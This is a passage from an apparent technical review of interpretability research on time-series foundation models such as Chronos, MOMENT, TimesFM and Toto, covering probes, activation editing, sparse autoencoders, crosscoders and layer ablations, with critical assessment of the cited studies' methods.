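Models might also fail to represent the same properties, but shared failures often result from how the models are tested. Yang and colleagues found frequency among the hardest parameters to read out, while Chemeris and colleagues found it among the easiest. In *Aionoscope*, a probe typically explained 91 percent of the variance in a sine wave's frequency, even when two other components were present.

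The two studies used very different waves. Yang and colleagues used periods from 2.5 to 4,096 steps, so many 256-step windows contained less than one full cycle, and their noise had a standard deviation almost twice the wave's amplitude. In *Aionoscope*, every window contained at least one full cycle. The use of linear probes explains only a little of the difference in results, since replacing them with small neural networks raised the median score for frequency by 0.046 in the noisier test.

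Other shared failures probably come from the method or the models' design. In *Aionoscope*, the typical probe explained 2 percent of the variance in a sine wave's phase and none in its offset, the level around which it oscillates. Chemeris and colleagues averaged the activations over all positions, which blurs timing, and many models' input normalization removes much of the information about the offset. How well probes recovered amplitude varied more between models. For a sine wave, the typical probe explained 35 percent of the variance in amplitude, but the best explained 94 percent.

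Properties also become readable in a similar order in different models. *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* probed each layer of Chronos and MOMENT for the parameters of seven patterns. Most, including trends, sudden changes of level and dependence on the previous value, became readable by about the second layer. Changes in variance became easier to read in later layers. Sums of sine waves and waves with a distorted time axis were the hardest to read in every layer. Probing Chronos gave lower errors than probing MOMENT for every pattern.

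Yang and colleagues found a similar order in a more varied set of models. In eight of the nine models, six of the eight parameters reached 95 percent of their best score by the second layer. Seasonal persistence typically reached that threshold a quarter of the way through the network, and oscillation frequency more than a third of the way through. The structure of the task may explain this order, because both properties require comparing values that are far apart. The timing still varied between models, and in Chronos-2 frequency reached the threshold only after 83 percent of the layers. Time-MoE scored far lower than the others in its first layer, perhaps because its input units are single values, but it mostly caught up within a quarter of its depth.

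### Combinations of properties

A probe trained on simple patterns may fail on combinations of them. In the study of Chronos and MOMENT, probes trained on series with one pattern had higher errors when applied without retraining to series with two. But a second test on Chronos appears to show the opposite. Adding the activation vectors for two separate patterns gave a vector that pointed in almost the same direction as the one for their combination. The main exception was sine waves combined with a sudden change of level.

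These results are compatible. Suppose the activations for two patterns, $h_1$ and $h_2$, add exactly. A probe for the first pattern then computes

$$w^{\top}(h_1+h_2) + b = \hat{z}_1 + w^{\top}h_2$$

and the last term is an error unless $h_2$ is perpendicular to $w$. Perfect addition can therefore still mislead a frozen probe. The near-perfect cosines may also exaggerate how well the vectors add, because activations in one model often have a large component in common, whatever the input.

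New probes trained on the combined series can usually still recover the information. When Yang and colleagues added a second, higher tone to an oscillation, probe scores for the lower tone's frequency fell by at most 0.04 in seven models, by 0.08 in TTM and by 0.13 in Moirai.

A probe can also fail on data unlike its training data. In the study of Toto, a probe trained on BOOM estimated how far a system's variables shift in the same direction at once. On public datasets from other fields, it did worse than always guessing the mean. If the direction that reveals a property can differ between datasets within one model, comparing directions between models requires using the same test series.

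### Similar information, different forecasts

To test whether models use what the probes find, Yang and colleagues generated pairs of series with the same noise and all but one parameter the same. Suppose the second series in a pair has a slope 0.02 higher. Its true continuation then also rises faster by 0.02 per step, and the forecast should change to match. If $\Delta y$ is the correct change over the forecast period and $\Delta\hat{y}$ the model's change, both with their averages subtracted, the response is

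$$u = \frac{\langle \Delta\hat{y},\, \Delta y\rangle}{\|\Delta y\|^2}$$

A forecast whose slope rises by only 0.01 scores 0.5, and one whose slope falls scores below zero. Yang and colleagues averaged this score over many pairs and divided the average by the score of a reference forecaster that knows the law. The median of this ratio, as noted earlier, was only 0.46. The table compares readability with response for three of the seven parameters.

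| Model | Trend slope: readability | Response | Frequency: readability | Response | Persistence: readability | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.37 | 1.01 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Toto 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Moirai 1.1 (small) | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
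| Sundial | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Time-MoE | 1.00 | −0.45 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| TTM | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Timer-XL | 1.00 | −0.82 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.74 |

The slope can be read almost perfectly from eight models, but how their forecasts respond to it ranges from 0.92 to −0.82. In Time-MoE, TTM and Timer-XL, a steeper rise in the input makes the forecast tilt further downward. The probes for the underlying law still identified 94, 87 and 96 percent of trends correctly in these three models, so the reversal does not come from mistaking a trend for something else. Their forecasts tend to turn back toward earlier values, as if the series were mean-reverting. Across all nine models, the tendency to continue or reverse a trend has a rank correlation of 0.97 with the response to slope.

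TimesFM-2.5 has two output layers that receive the same activations, one trained to forecast the median and the other the mean. The response to trend slope is 0.92 through the median layer and 0.65 through the mean layer, so the activations alone do not determine it.

How well a property can be read out matters more when readability is limited. For oscillation frequency, the rank correlation between the models' readability scores and their responses is 0.92. Forecasting skill also matters, but it does not guarantee a correct response. In 49 of the 63 combinations, the model forecast more accurately than a simple baseline on a separate validation set, but five of these 49 still had a negative response.

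The response also depends on the rest of the series. Yang and colleagues added artificial trends to real recordings, making each trend as large as the recording's own variation, and compared the forecasts with a simple continuation of the added trend. Over all nine models, the response was 0.89 on electricity consumption and 0.71 on weather, but −0.62 on measurements from electrical transformers. If similar trends in real data often reverse, a weaker response might give a better forecast.

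### What happens when researchers edit the activations

A weak response could mean that the later layers are incapable of producing the right forecast change. To test this, Yang and colleagues computed the Jacobian $J$, a matrix that gives the effect of a tiny change in each activation coordinate on each forecast value. They then solved for a small edit $v$ that should produce the correct change:

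$$v = \arg\min_{v}\ \|Jv-\Delta y\|^2 + \lambda\|v\|^2$$

Scaling the edits and running the remaining layers gave a median response of 1.00, with an error of 6 percent. The later layers can therefore produce the right response. But a suitable edit will nearly always exist, because it can adjust thousands of coordinates to match only 16 forecast values.

Changing the input moved the activations in a very different direction from the edit, with a median cosine of 0.028. Yang and colleagues also found that 99.6 percent of this movement, measured by squared length, was in directions with no immediate effect on the forecast. Even a random movement would score about 99.8 percent in TimesFM-2.5, because the edit covers 10,240 coordinates and at most 16 independent directions can affect 16 forecast values.

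In a typical combination of model and parameter, 16 directions common to the edits for different series were enough to retain 90 percent of the edits' effect. Yang and colleagues call this a shared subspace, but it is shared between inputs to one model, and they did not compare subspaces between models.

A control with shuffled targets further limits what the shared structure means. Yang and colleagues gave each series the correct forecast change for another series from the same law and recomputed the edits. The number of directions needed was the same in 51 of 63 combinations, and the correct targets gave a clearly more compact subspace in only six. The solution for the edit suggests why:

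$$v = J^{\top}(JJ^{\top}+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta y$$

For any target, the edit is a weighted sum of the 16 rows of $J$. If $J$ changes little from one series to the next, the edits will stay within roughly the same 16 directions. Completely random targets needed more directions in many combinations, so the typical shape of a law's responses also contributes. Even so, two networks could both have compact subspaces just because they produce short forecasts.

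The best direction for reading out a property can also be a poor one for changing the forecast. Yang and colleagues moved activations along a probe's direction in 16 combinations, and the median response was only 0.03, compared with 0.59 for edits that a linear predictor estimated from the activations.

Wiliński and colleagues obtained larger effects by steering Chronos and MOMENT, that is, by adding a fixed vector to the activations. They had first used probes to find the layers and positions that best separate straight lines from sine waves. For each layer $i$, they then subtracted the median activations for lines, $M_i^{\text{line}}$, from those for sine waves, $M_i^{\text{sine}}$, and added a multiple of the difference:

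$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \lambda\,(M_i^{\text{sine}} - M_i^{\text{line}})$$

This edit could make both models forecast a periodic continuation of a flat series, and it worked better when applied at all positions than at one. The result is weaker evidence of a periodicity feature than it may seem. If a series' original activations are close to $M_i^{\text{line}}$ and $\lambda$ is 1, the edited activations are close to $M_i^{\text{sine}}$. The later layers then receive roughly the activations that a sine wave would produce, so any model that can forecast sine waves should produce a periodic forecast.

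The same problem affects the study with the most dramatic results. Sanyal, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *time2time*, transplanted activation statistics between stock-market crashes and calm periods, using 128-day windows of the NASDAQ-100 index. They standardized each activation coordinate over the target window, then gave it the mean and standard deviation from the donor window:

$$\tilde{h} = \frac{h-\mu_{\text{target}}}{\sigma_{\text{target}}}\,\sigma_{\text{donor}} + \mu_{\text{donor}}$$

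Crash statistics turned forecasts for calm periods sharply downward, and calm statistics reduced the predicted falls during crashes. The effect held in both Toto 1.0, a decoder, and four sizes of the original Chronos, an encoder-decoder. Toto and Chronos forecasts shifted by similar amounts for the same pairs of periods.

In Toto, however, the transplant replaces nearly all the information from the target. A 128-day window makes only two patches, and standardizing two unequal numbers always gives +1 and −1. The target therefore contributes only the order of the two values in each coordinate, and the donor alone determines their size. Activations so close to those for a crash would be expected to produce a falling forecast. The Chronos result is more informative because Chronos has a token for each day, so more of the target's pattern is kept.

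Sanyal and colleagues also conclude that the models encode the severity of a crash, because statistics from 2000 produced steeper forecast falls than those from 2008, and statistics from 2020 produced the mildest. But the 2020 window runs until 6 June, by which time the index had recovered its losses, so the milder forecasts might simply reflect that recovery.

Another exchange of activations had no consistent effect on forecasts. The study of Toto and MOMENT on BOOM blended in activations from series that were about to have a sudden burst. In both models, this raised a probe's estimate of future burstiness more than activations from comparison series did, but Toto's forecasts did not become consistently burstier, and MOMENT's did not become consistently more accurate. For Toto, the probe explained only about 11 percent of the variance in future bursts, which was no more than what six simple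 statistics of the input explained. A coming burst is mostly not visible in the donor's window, whereas a crash already is, so the donor's activations had little to add to the forecast.

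## Sparse features and whether they can be matched between models

A probe can show that two forecasting models both encode the period of a cycle, but not whether they divide that information into features in the same way. One might have separate features for daily and weekly cycles, while the other has a single feature for any repetition. To check whether each feature in one model has a counterpart in the other, researchers need a list of each model's features, including those they didn't think to probe for.

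### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A network can have more features than coordinates. If only a few features are active at a time, they can lie along overlapping directions without interfering much, an arrangement called superposition. Single coordinates are then hard to interpret, because each one contributes to many features. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to undo the overlap by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

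The forecasting model stays frozen. For each of its activations $h$, a Top-K sparse autoencoder does the following:

1. It gives every feature in the dictionary a score, $a = W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}$.
2. It keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives the code $z$.
3. It adds up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its score:

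$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $d_j$, the direction of feature $j$, is a column of the decoder matrix, and $z_j$ is the feature's activity. With scores of 3.1, 0.4, 2.2 and −0.5 and $k = 2$, the code is (3.1, 0, 2.2, 0), and the reconstruction is $3.1d_1 + 2.2d_3$ plus the constant. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2$. An older version has no fixed $k$ and adds a penalty on total activity instead:

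$$\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j |z_j|$$

Both losses reward accurate reconstruction from few features. Neither requires a feature to mean anything to a person or to matter to the forecast.

### Matching two dictionaries

For two dictionaries trained on the same model, researchers can compare the directions themselves, usually by cosine. Between two different models, whose axes do not correspond, they have to compare when the features are active instead. If both models process the same series $x$, the similarity of feature $i$ in Model P and feature $j$ in Model Q is

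$$r_{ij} = \mathrm{corr}\big(z_i^{P}(x),\; z_j^{Q}(x)\big)$$

If the models have different patch lengths, researchers can first average the activity within shared time bins, as they can with activations.

Suppose each model has three features and the test set has eight series. The table shows which features are active on each series.

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
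| P: any jump in level | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P: daily cycle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P: spike | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Q: upward jump | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q: downward jump | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q: daily cycle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The correlations are:

| | Q: upward jump | Q: downward jump | Q: daily cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
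| P: any jump | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| P: daily cycle | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| P: spike | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |

The simplest rule matches each feature to its most correlated counterpart, so both of Q's jump features match P's single one. One-to-one assignment instead uses each feature only once and chooses the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total correlation, $\sum_i r_{i,\pi(i)}$, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. Here it pairs the two cycle features, pairs P's jump feature with one of Q's two (they tie), and pairs P's spike feature with Q's other jump feature. Requiring a minimum correlation, say 0.7, removes that last false match, but it also removes the jump match. Only one feature in three then counts as matched, even though P's jump feature is exactly the sum of Q's two.

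The choice of series can also create false matches. On series 1, 3, 7 and 8 alone, every series with a jump also has a daily cycle, so P's jump feature and Q's cycle feature have a correlation of 1.

### One dictionary for both models

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning a single dictionary for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method for comparing layers and models. For two models, the activity of all features on a series is

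$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{P}h^{P}(x) + W_{\text{enc}}^{Q}h^{Q}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each model has its own decoder, which reconstructs that model's activations from the common activity. The loss adds up the errors for both models and a penalty on activity:

$$\sum_{m\in\{P,Q\}}\Big(\|h^{m}-\hat{h}^{m}\|^2 + \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i^{m}\|\Big)$$

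A feature can therefore have a different direction in each model, as long as it is active on the same inputs. The relative length of the two directions indicates which model it belongs to:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{P}\|}{\|d_i^{P}\|+\|d_i^{Q}\|}$$

A value near 0.5 suggests a shared feature, and a value near 1 suggests one found only in P.

Crosscoders tend to exaggerate sharing. In the example, a crosscoder could describe both models with four features: upward jumps, downward jumps, daily cycles and spikes. The two jump features would have the same direction in P, because P does not distinguish upward from downward jumps, but both could have an $R$ of 0.5 and count as shared. The encoder can separate the two kinds of jump using Q alone. Giving each model its own jump features would incur the same activity penalty but take up three places in the dictionary instead of two, so sharing leaves more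 room for other features when space is limited.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) encountered this problem in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* when they used a crosscoder to compare two separately developed language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average $R$ of only 0.89. Their method reserves part of the dictionary for each model, 5 percent in this comparison, and prevents those features from helping to reconstruct the other model's activations. In a simulation with known features, this method found more of the features that only one model had, but it usually also produced more false positives.

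They also tested whether the shared part of the dictionary aligned the two models. They took a direction that makes Llama flatter the user and used the shared features to translate it into Qwen's activations. The translated direction made Qwen flatter the user too. A similar test for forecasting models could translate a trend direction from Chronos to MOMENT and measure whether it changes the slope of MOMENT's forecasts.

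### Features found in Chronos and MOMENT

*Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) provides the most detailed catalog of features in a time series foundation model. Mishra trained Top-K autoencoders at six points in Chronos-T5-Large, the 710-million-parameter version of the original Chronos. Each autoencoder rewrote activations of 1,024 numbers using a dictionary of 8,192 features, with up to 64 active at once.

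To label the features, Mishra ran artificial series with known properties through the model and correlated each feature's activity with those properties. The ten labels included upward trend, seasonality and high volatility, and features that correlated with none of the properties were labeled "unknown". Early in the encoder, at block 5, the most common label was high frequency. In the middle, at block 11, 1,024 of about 2,100 labeled features responded to upward shifts in level and only 45 to seasonality. In the final block, seasonality was the most common label, with 1,439 features.

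Mishra describes the middle of the encoder as a hub for detecting change. The final block has 1,097 features for upward shifts, slightly more than the middle block, but they make up a much smaller share of its labeled features. Information about level shifts is also present before the middle, since probes can decode it from about the second layer of Chronos. The middle block has fewer than ten features for downward shifts. A general change detector would presumably need features for both directions, so the imbalance may come from the labeling method or the artificial series.

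Overall, 82.8 percent of the features have no label, and many of these may never be active. At the three encoder blocks, 4.8, 23.3 and 54.0 percent of features were active, and 4.9, 25.8 and 59.8 percent received labels.

Mishra then removed features one at a time by setting their activity to zero, decoding the result and putting it back into Chronos. All 392 removals made forecasts of electrical transformer data worse, as measured by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), an error measure for probabilistic forecasts. In a second test, Mishra removed features cumulatively.

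| Encoder block | Features tested | Median rise in CRPS from removing one | Largest rise | CRPS as features are removed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 to 21.54 |
| 11 | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 to 25.32 |
| 23 (final) | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 to 2.73 |
| 23, larger test | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 3.59 to 3.58 |

The last row is doubtful evidence that individual features matter. Removing any one of 200 features raised the error by almost the same amount, but removing all 200 together changed nothing. This is probably because Mishra compared each result with the unmodified Chronos. The autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, so replacing the original activations with its output makes the forecast worse, whichever feature is removed. Against that baseline, every removal in the final block would look harmful even if none of the features mattered.

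Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, use a measure that avoids this problem. TSAE is a sparse autoencoder designed for forecasters, and they tested it mainly on PatchTST, a small transformer trained on one dataset at a time. They compare the forecast without feature $i$ with the forecast from the full reconstruction:

$$\mathrm{FIS}_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(\hat{h}^{(-i)}),\,y) - \ell(f(\hat{h}),\,y)\big]$$

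Here $f$ is the rest of the forecasting model, $\ell$ is the forecast error, and $\hat{h}^{(-i)}$ is the reconstruction without the feature. Both terms include the reconstruction error, so their difference comes from the feature itself.

The results for the middle of the encoder are more convincing, because the effect of removing a feature there varies widely. Removing the most important one raised CRPS by about 30 times the median increase, which a constant reconstruction error cannot explain. However, removing it alone did more damage than removing 64 features together, and some of these figures may be noisy because they use only four sampled forecasts per window. Mishra also infers the role of change detection from the mix of labels in the block, rather than from the labels of the features whose removal did the most damage.

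Two workshop papers report features in other models. In *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models*, Divo, Kraus and colleagues (2026) found sparse features in Chronos-2 that align with coherent temporal patterns. *TimeSAE: Mechanistic Interpretability for Time-Series Foundation Models* studies the large version of MOMENT. The paper's autoencoder leaves 99.9 percent of features inactive at a time and explains 79 percent of the variance in the activations. Changing the activity of certain features shifts MOMENT's forecasts in predictable, roughly linear ways. The unexplained 21 percent could contain other features that matter to the forecast.

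*TimeSAE: Causal Sparse Decoding for Faithful Explanations of Black-Box Time Series Models* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes an unrelated method with the same name. This method trains a sparse autoencoder on the time series itself and uses only the inputs and outputs of the model it explains. Its dictionary describes patterns in the data that affect a prediction, so two models could receive similar explanations even if they have nothing in common internally.

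### Why similar labels do not prove a match

Nobody seems to know whether the feature catalogs for Chronos, Chronos-2 and MOMENT overlap. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have matched individual features between forecasting models from different families. Mishra leaves comparisons between architectures to future work. In November, *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) still cited Mishra's study as the latest application of sparse autoencoders to time series foundation models.

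Comparing labels is an unreliable way to match features between models, because two features with the same label can respond to different patterns. For example, if Chronos and MOMENT both had a "seasonality" feature, one could respond to any daily cycle and the other only to the peaks of weekly cycles.

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured how often different features in language models get the same label, using 722 features that experts had labeled by hand in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. There were 235 different labels, and 82.1 percent of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features in 18 layers. According to the experts' notes, some of these features were active in scientific text, some in several languages and some mainly after prepositions.

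Labels for time series are even coarser. Mishra's ten labels cover 8,462 features, an average of about 846 each. If a second model had a similar catalog, two features sharing a label would be one of hundreds of thousands of possible pairs. The labels also depend on the artificial series. If the test set contained no spikes, a feature for spikes might correlate with level shifts and receive that label.

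Finding interpretable features in a model is not evidence that training produced them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Heap and colleagues, who obtained plausible explanations for features from transformers with random weights. The same could happen in forecasting models if features respond to patterns that survive from the input. Cataloging the features of an untrained Chronos would show how many of Mishra's labels require training.

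### Training two dictionaries on one model

Before expecting features to match between models, it makes sense to check whether they match between two autoencoders trained on the same model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports this check for language models. The two autoencoders processed identical activations in the same order and differed only in their random seed. Paulo and Belrose matched features one to one and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other autoencoder.

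For Pythia 160M, dictionaries of about 32,000 features shared only 42 percent of them. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 features shared 30 percent. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a single dictionary can lack interpretable features that another contains.

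The overlap between dictionaries depends heavily on the training settings. It was lower for larger dictionaries and for those that allowed more features to be active at once, and higher after longer training. Top-K autoencoders, the kind Mishra used for Chronos, were more sensitive to the seed than the older kind with an activity penalty. Mishra's dictionaries are smaller than those for Pythia, which may make them more reproducible, but measuring by how much would require training them again with a different seed.

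Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement between runs. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2, and estimated that a feature had on average about a 0.75 probability of reappearing in another run. Most features reappeared either in nearly all runs or in almost none. This result is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a less strict rule that required only the decoder directions to match, and the two studies used different models and layers.

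Individual unstable features had little effect. Removing a set of stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio that roughly compensates for the unstable features being active less often. Matching the stable features would therefore cover most of what affects the output.

Together, however, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Suppose a forecasting model stores the position within the week in a four-dimensional region. One dictionary might represent it with four perpendicular directions, and another with four equal mixtures of those directions. Every cosine between the two sets would be 0.5 or −0.5, so none would pass the 0.7 threshold, even though both sets span the same space. Researchers could detect this kind of agreement between models by applying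 canonical correlation to the activity of groups of features.

Any future match rate between forecasting families should therefore be compared with the match rate between two dictionaries trained on the same model. For example, if 30 percent of Chronos features had a match in MOMENT and only 40 percent had a match in a second Chronos dictionary, the two models would share three quarters of what the method can reproduce. Both percentages would have to come from the same matching rule, so features would have to be matched by correlated activity even between the two Chronos dictionaries.

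The choice of matching rule seems to matter little within one model. Gerasimov and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose both found almost the same matches whether or not they required a one-to-one pairing. The choice could matter more between forecasting families, where a single feature in one model may be split into several in the other.

### How many features there are to match

Sparse autoencoders are most useful when a network packs many features into few dimensions, which small forecasting models may not need to do. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) trained single-layer versions of PatchTST on eight standard benchmarks. These models forecast about as well as the published three-layer model on several benchmarks, but clearly worse on road traffic. Yıldırım then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations inside the MLP, using dictionaries with half to four times as many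 features as the MLP had units (16 to 128 features for the smallest networks).

When Yıldırım replaced the network's activations with dictionary reconstructions, the largest and smallest dictionaries differed by only 0.214 percent in forecast error on average. If the network relied on superposition, a larger dictionary should preserve the forecast better because it would separate more of the overlapping features. Multiplying the activity of the ten most active features by five moved the forecasts by about 0.03 on standardized data.

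This is reasonable evidence that superposition is unnecessary on these benchmarks, which is all that Yıldırım claims, but weaker evidence that it is absent. The larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately, and on most datasets more than 90 percent of their features were active at some point. The network could contain overlapping features that these forecasts don't need. Yıldırım also acknowledges that attention and the residual stream may contain structure that the MLP activations don't show.

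Foundation models handle far more kinds of series, so the result may not apply to them. Mishra's figures for Chronos suggest it might hold in some layers but not others. About 390 features were active at block 5, fewer than the 1,024 dimensions available, but about 4,400 were active at the final encoder block. The higher count is consistent with superposition, although an autoencoder can also split one feature into several.

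If early layers have few features, they may be the easiest place to start matching, because small dictionaries tend to be more reproducible and there are fewer pairs to confuse. But a match there might only reflect the shared input.

### A crosscoder for two related forecasters

*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* comes closest to matching features between forecasters. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) turned the language model Qwen3-0.6B into a forecaster by fine-tuning it on the GIFT-Eval corpus. To find out which features it kept, they trained a crosscoder on each layer of the original and fine-tuned models. Each crosscoder had 4,096 features, with 64 active at a time. The original model received the series as decimal numbers written out in text, and the fine-tuned model as binned values.

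Some features were active in both the original model and the fine-tuned one. A feature in layer 10 responded to series that jump from near zero to a high plateau. It was active on 50.4 percent of windows in the original model and 41.8 percent in the fine-tuned one. On Wikipedia articles, the same feature in the original model responded to passages full of measurements and unit conversions. Another feature responded to isolated spikes in time series and to accounts of naval battles that gave precise times.

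These two models are not independently trained, because one started from the other's weights. Roger and colleagues' crosscoder relies on this by passing each model's activations separately through the same encoder, whereas Lindsey and colleagues give each model its own. A shared encoder makes sense only if a given direction represents roughly the same thing in both models, as it may after fine-tuning. It would be meaningless for Chronos and MOMENT, because their axes are unrelated.

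The criterion for a shared feature is also loose. Roger and colleagues counted a feature as shared if it was active on at least 1 percent of windows in each model, without requiring the windows to be the same. If two unrelated features had the same activity rates as the shared feature in layer 10, they would be active together on about 21 percent of windows by chance. Correlating the feature's activity in the two models, window by window, would be a better test.

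Roger and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture as the fine-tuned model on the same series, but starting from random weights. On five artificial waveforms, the CKA between the two networks' middle layers ranged from 0.855 to 0.988. Their geometry still differed: for a sine wave, two principal components captured 72 to 73 percent of the variance in three layers of the network trained from scratch, but only 25 to 41 percent in the fine-tuned one. High CKA on such simple inputs doesn't establish whether the two networks have the same individual features. A crosscoder with a separate encoder for each network could test that, but Roger and colleagues applied theirs only to the original model and its fine-tuned version.

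## Shared mechanisms and shared forecasting errors

Two models share a mechanism if they have components that do the same job in producing a forecast. Finding components that look alike doesn't establish this. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed each of a translation model's 48 attention heads in turn. Some heads with readable attention patterns were dispensable, and some with obscure patterns were critical. To find out what a component does, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the output.

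The usual intervention is an ablation, which sets a component's output to zero. If removing one head from Chronos stopped it from copying earlier patterns but left its other forecasts intact, and removing one head from TimesFM had the same effect, that would be good evidence of a shared mechanism. An ablation that does little damage is harder to interpret, because the component may not contribute to the forecasts, or later components may compensate for its loss, as they sometimes do in language models.

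### Removing layers from five models

Bao and colleagues (ICML 2026) ablated parts of Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM-2.5, Toto 1.0 and Moirai 1.1. They tested all of them on GIFT-Eval except the original Chronos, which runs slowly, so they tested it mainly on simulated chaotic systems.

Tests on five models measured how far the forecasts changed when single layers or groups of consecutive layers were removed. In all five, removing the first and last layers changed the forecasts most, and removing the middle layers changed them least. In TimesFM-2.5, removing every attention head in layer 10 barely changed the error on nearly all datasets, while removing every head in the first layer raised the error by at least 25 percent on almost all of them.

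The relative depth of the most dispensable heads varies between models. With layers numbered from zero, these heads are in layer 2 of 12 in Chronos-Bolt, layer 5 of 12 in Moirai, layer 10 of 20 in TimesFM-2.5 and layer 10 of 12 in Toto. The heads in Toto's final layer are also among its easiest to remove, so that layer's importance probably comes from its MLP.

The table shows what happened when Bao and colleagues removed many components at once. The first two error columns give the rise in average error across GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks, and the last two count individual tasks by their change in MASE.

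| Model | Heads removed | MLPs removed | Rise in MASE | Rise in CRPS | Tasks with a rise under 5% | Tasks with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 28% | 2 | 6.12% | 5.86% | 33 | 12 |
| Toto 1.0 | 29% | 0 | 3.54% | 3.60% | 41 | 30 |
| Toto 1.0 | 29% | 1 | 8.54% | 8.73% | 33 | 13 |
| Toto 1.0 | 43% | 0 | 10.10% | 9.97% | 26 | 14 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 28% | 6 | 4.24% | 0.19% | 32 | 27 |
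| Chronos-Bolt | 42% | 6 | 10.71% | 6.42% | 29 | 11 |

These average losses are modest for such large cuts, but the losses on some tasks were larger. The error of the ablated TimesFM-2.5 rose by 5 percent or more on at least 52 of the 97 tasks.

For Chronos, Bao and colleagues also applied the model's final output step after each decoder layer, which gives the forecast the network would make if it stopped there. The early layers introduced implausible continuations, the middle layers did not improve the forecast, and the last layer converged on one forecast. The middle layers may still contribute, because they could be computing information that the output step cannot yet decode.

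One of Bao and colleagues' measurements is evidence against redundancy. It estimates how many different directions a layer's heads write in. The score is 1 if all the heads' outputs are parallel and equals the number of heads if all are perpendicular. It was higher in Chronos's middle layers, which by this definition means that the heads there have more varied outputs, although Bao and colleagues take it as a sign of redundancy. These heads are therefore not copies of one another, even if the forecast may be able to do without them. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) likewise found that heads in the middle layers of language models are more distinctive than those in early and late layers.

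### Different models rely on different parts

Chronos-Bolt kept its accuracy after losing half of its MLPs, but Toto could not. Removing 29 percent of Toto's heads (about 42) raised its error by 3.54 percent, and removing a single MLP as well added another 5 points. TimesFM-2.5 was also much more sensitive to the loss of MLPs than Chronos-Bolt. This difference is as well supported as the similarity in the middle layers, and it suggests that the models distribute computation differently across their components.

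The comparison is slightly uneven. Bao and colleagues' update rule for encoder-decoder models follows the decoder, so they probably left Chronos-Bolt's encoder intact. Toto has no second stack of layers that could compensate. The Chronos-Bolt weights were also trained partly on GIFT-Eval data, whereas the test was zero-shot for Toto and TimesFM-2.5.

Bao and colleagues leave open how architecture determines what MLPs and attention each do. Kim and Kim (2026) studied this question in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, using small models each trained on one dataset. They used linear probes to find where three properties of a stretch of values become readable: its variance, its roughness and how evenly its power is spread over frequencies. In PatchTST with 16-value patches, the first layer's MLP raised probe accuracy by an average of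 20.4 percentage points and attention raised it by 6.4. With one value per token, the MLP added only 2.3 points and attention 10.9. An MLP processes each token separately, so when each token holds one value, it can't compute the variance of several values until attention has combined them.

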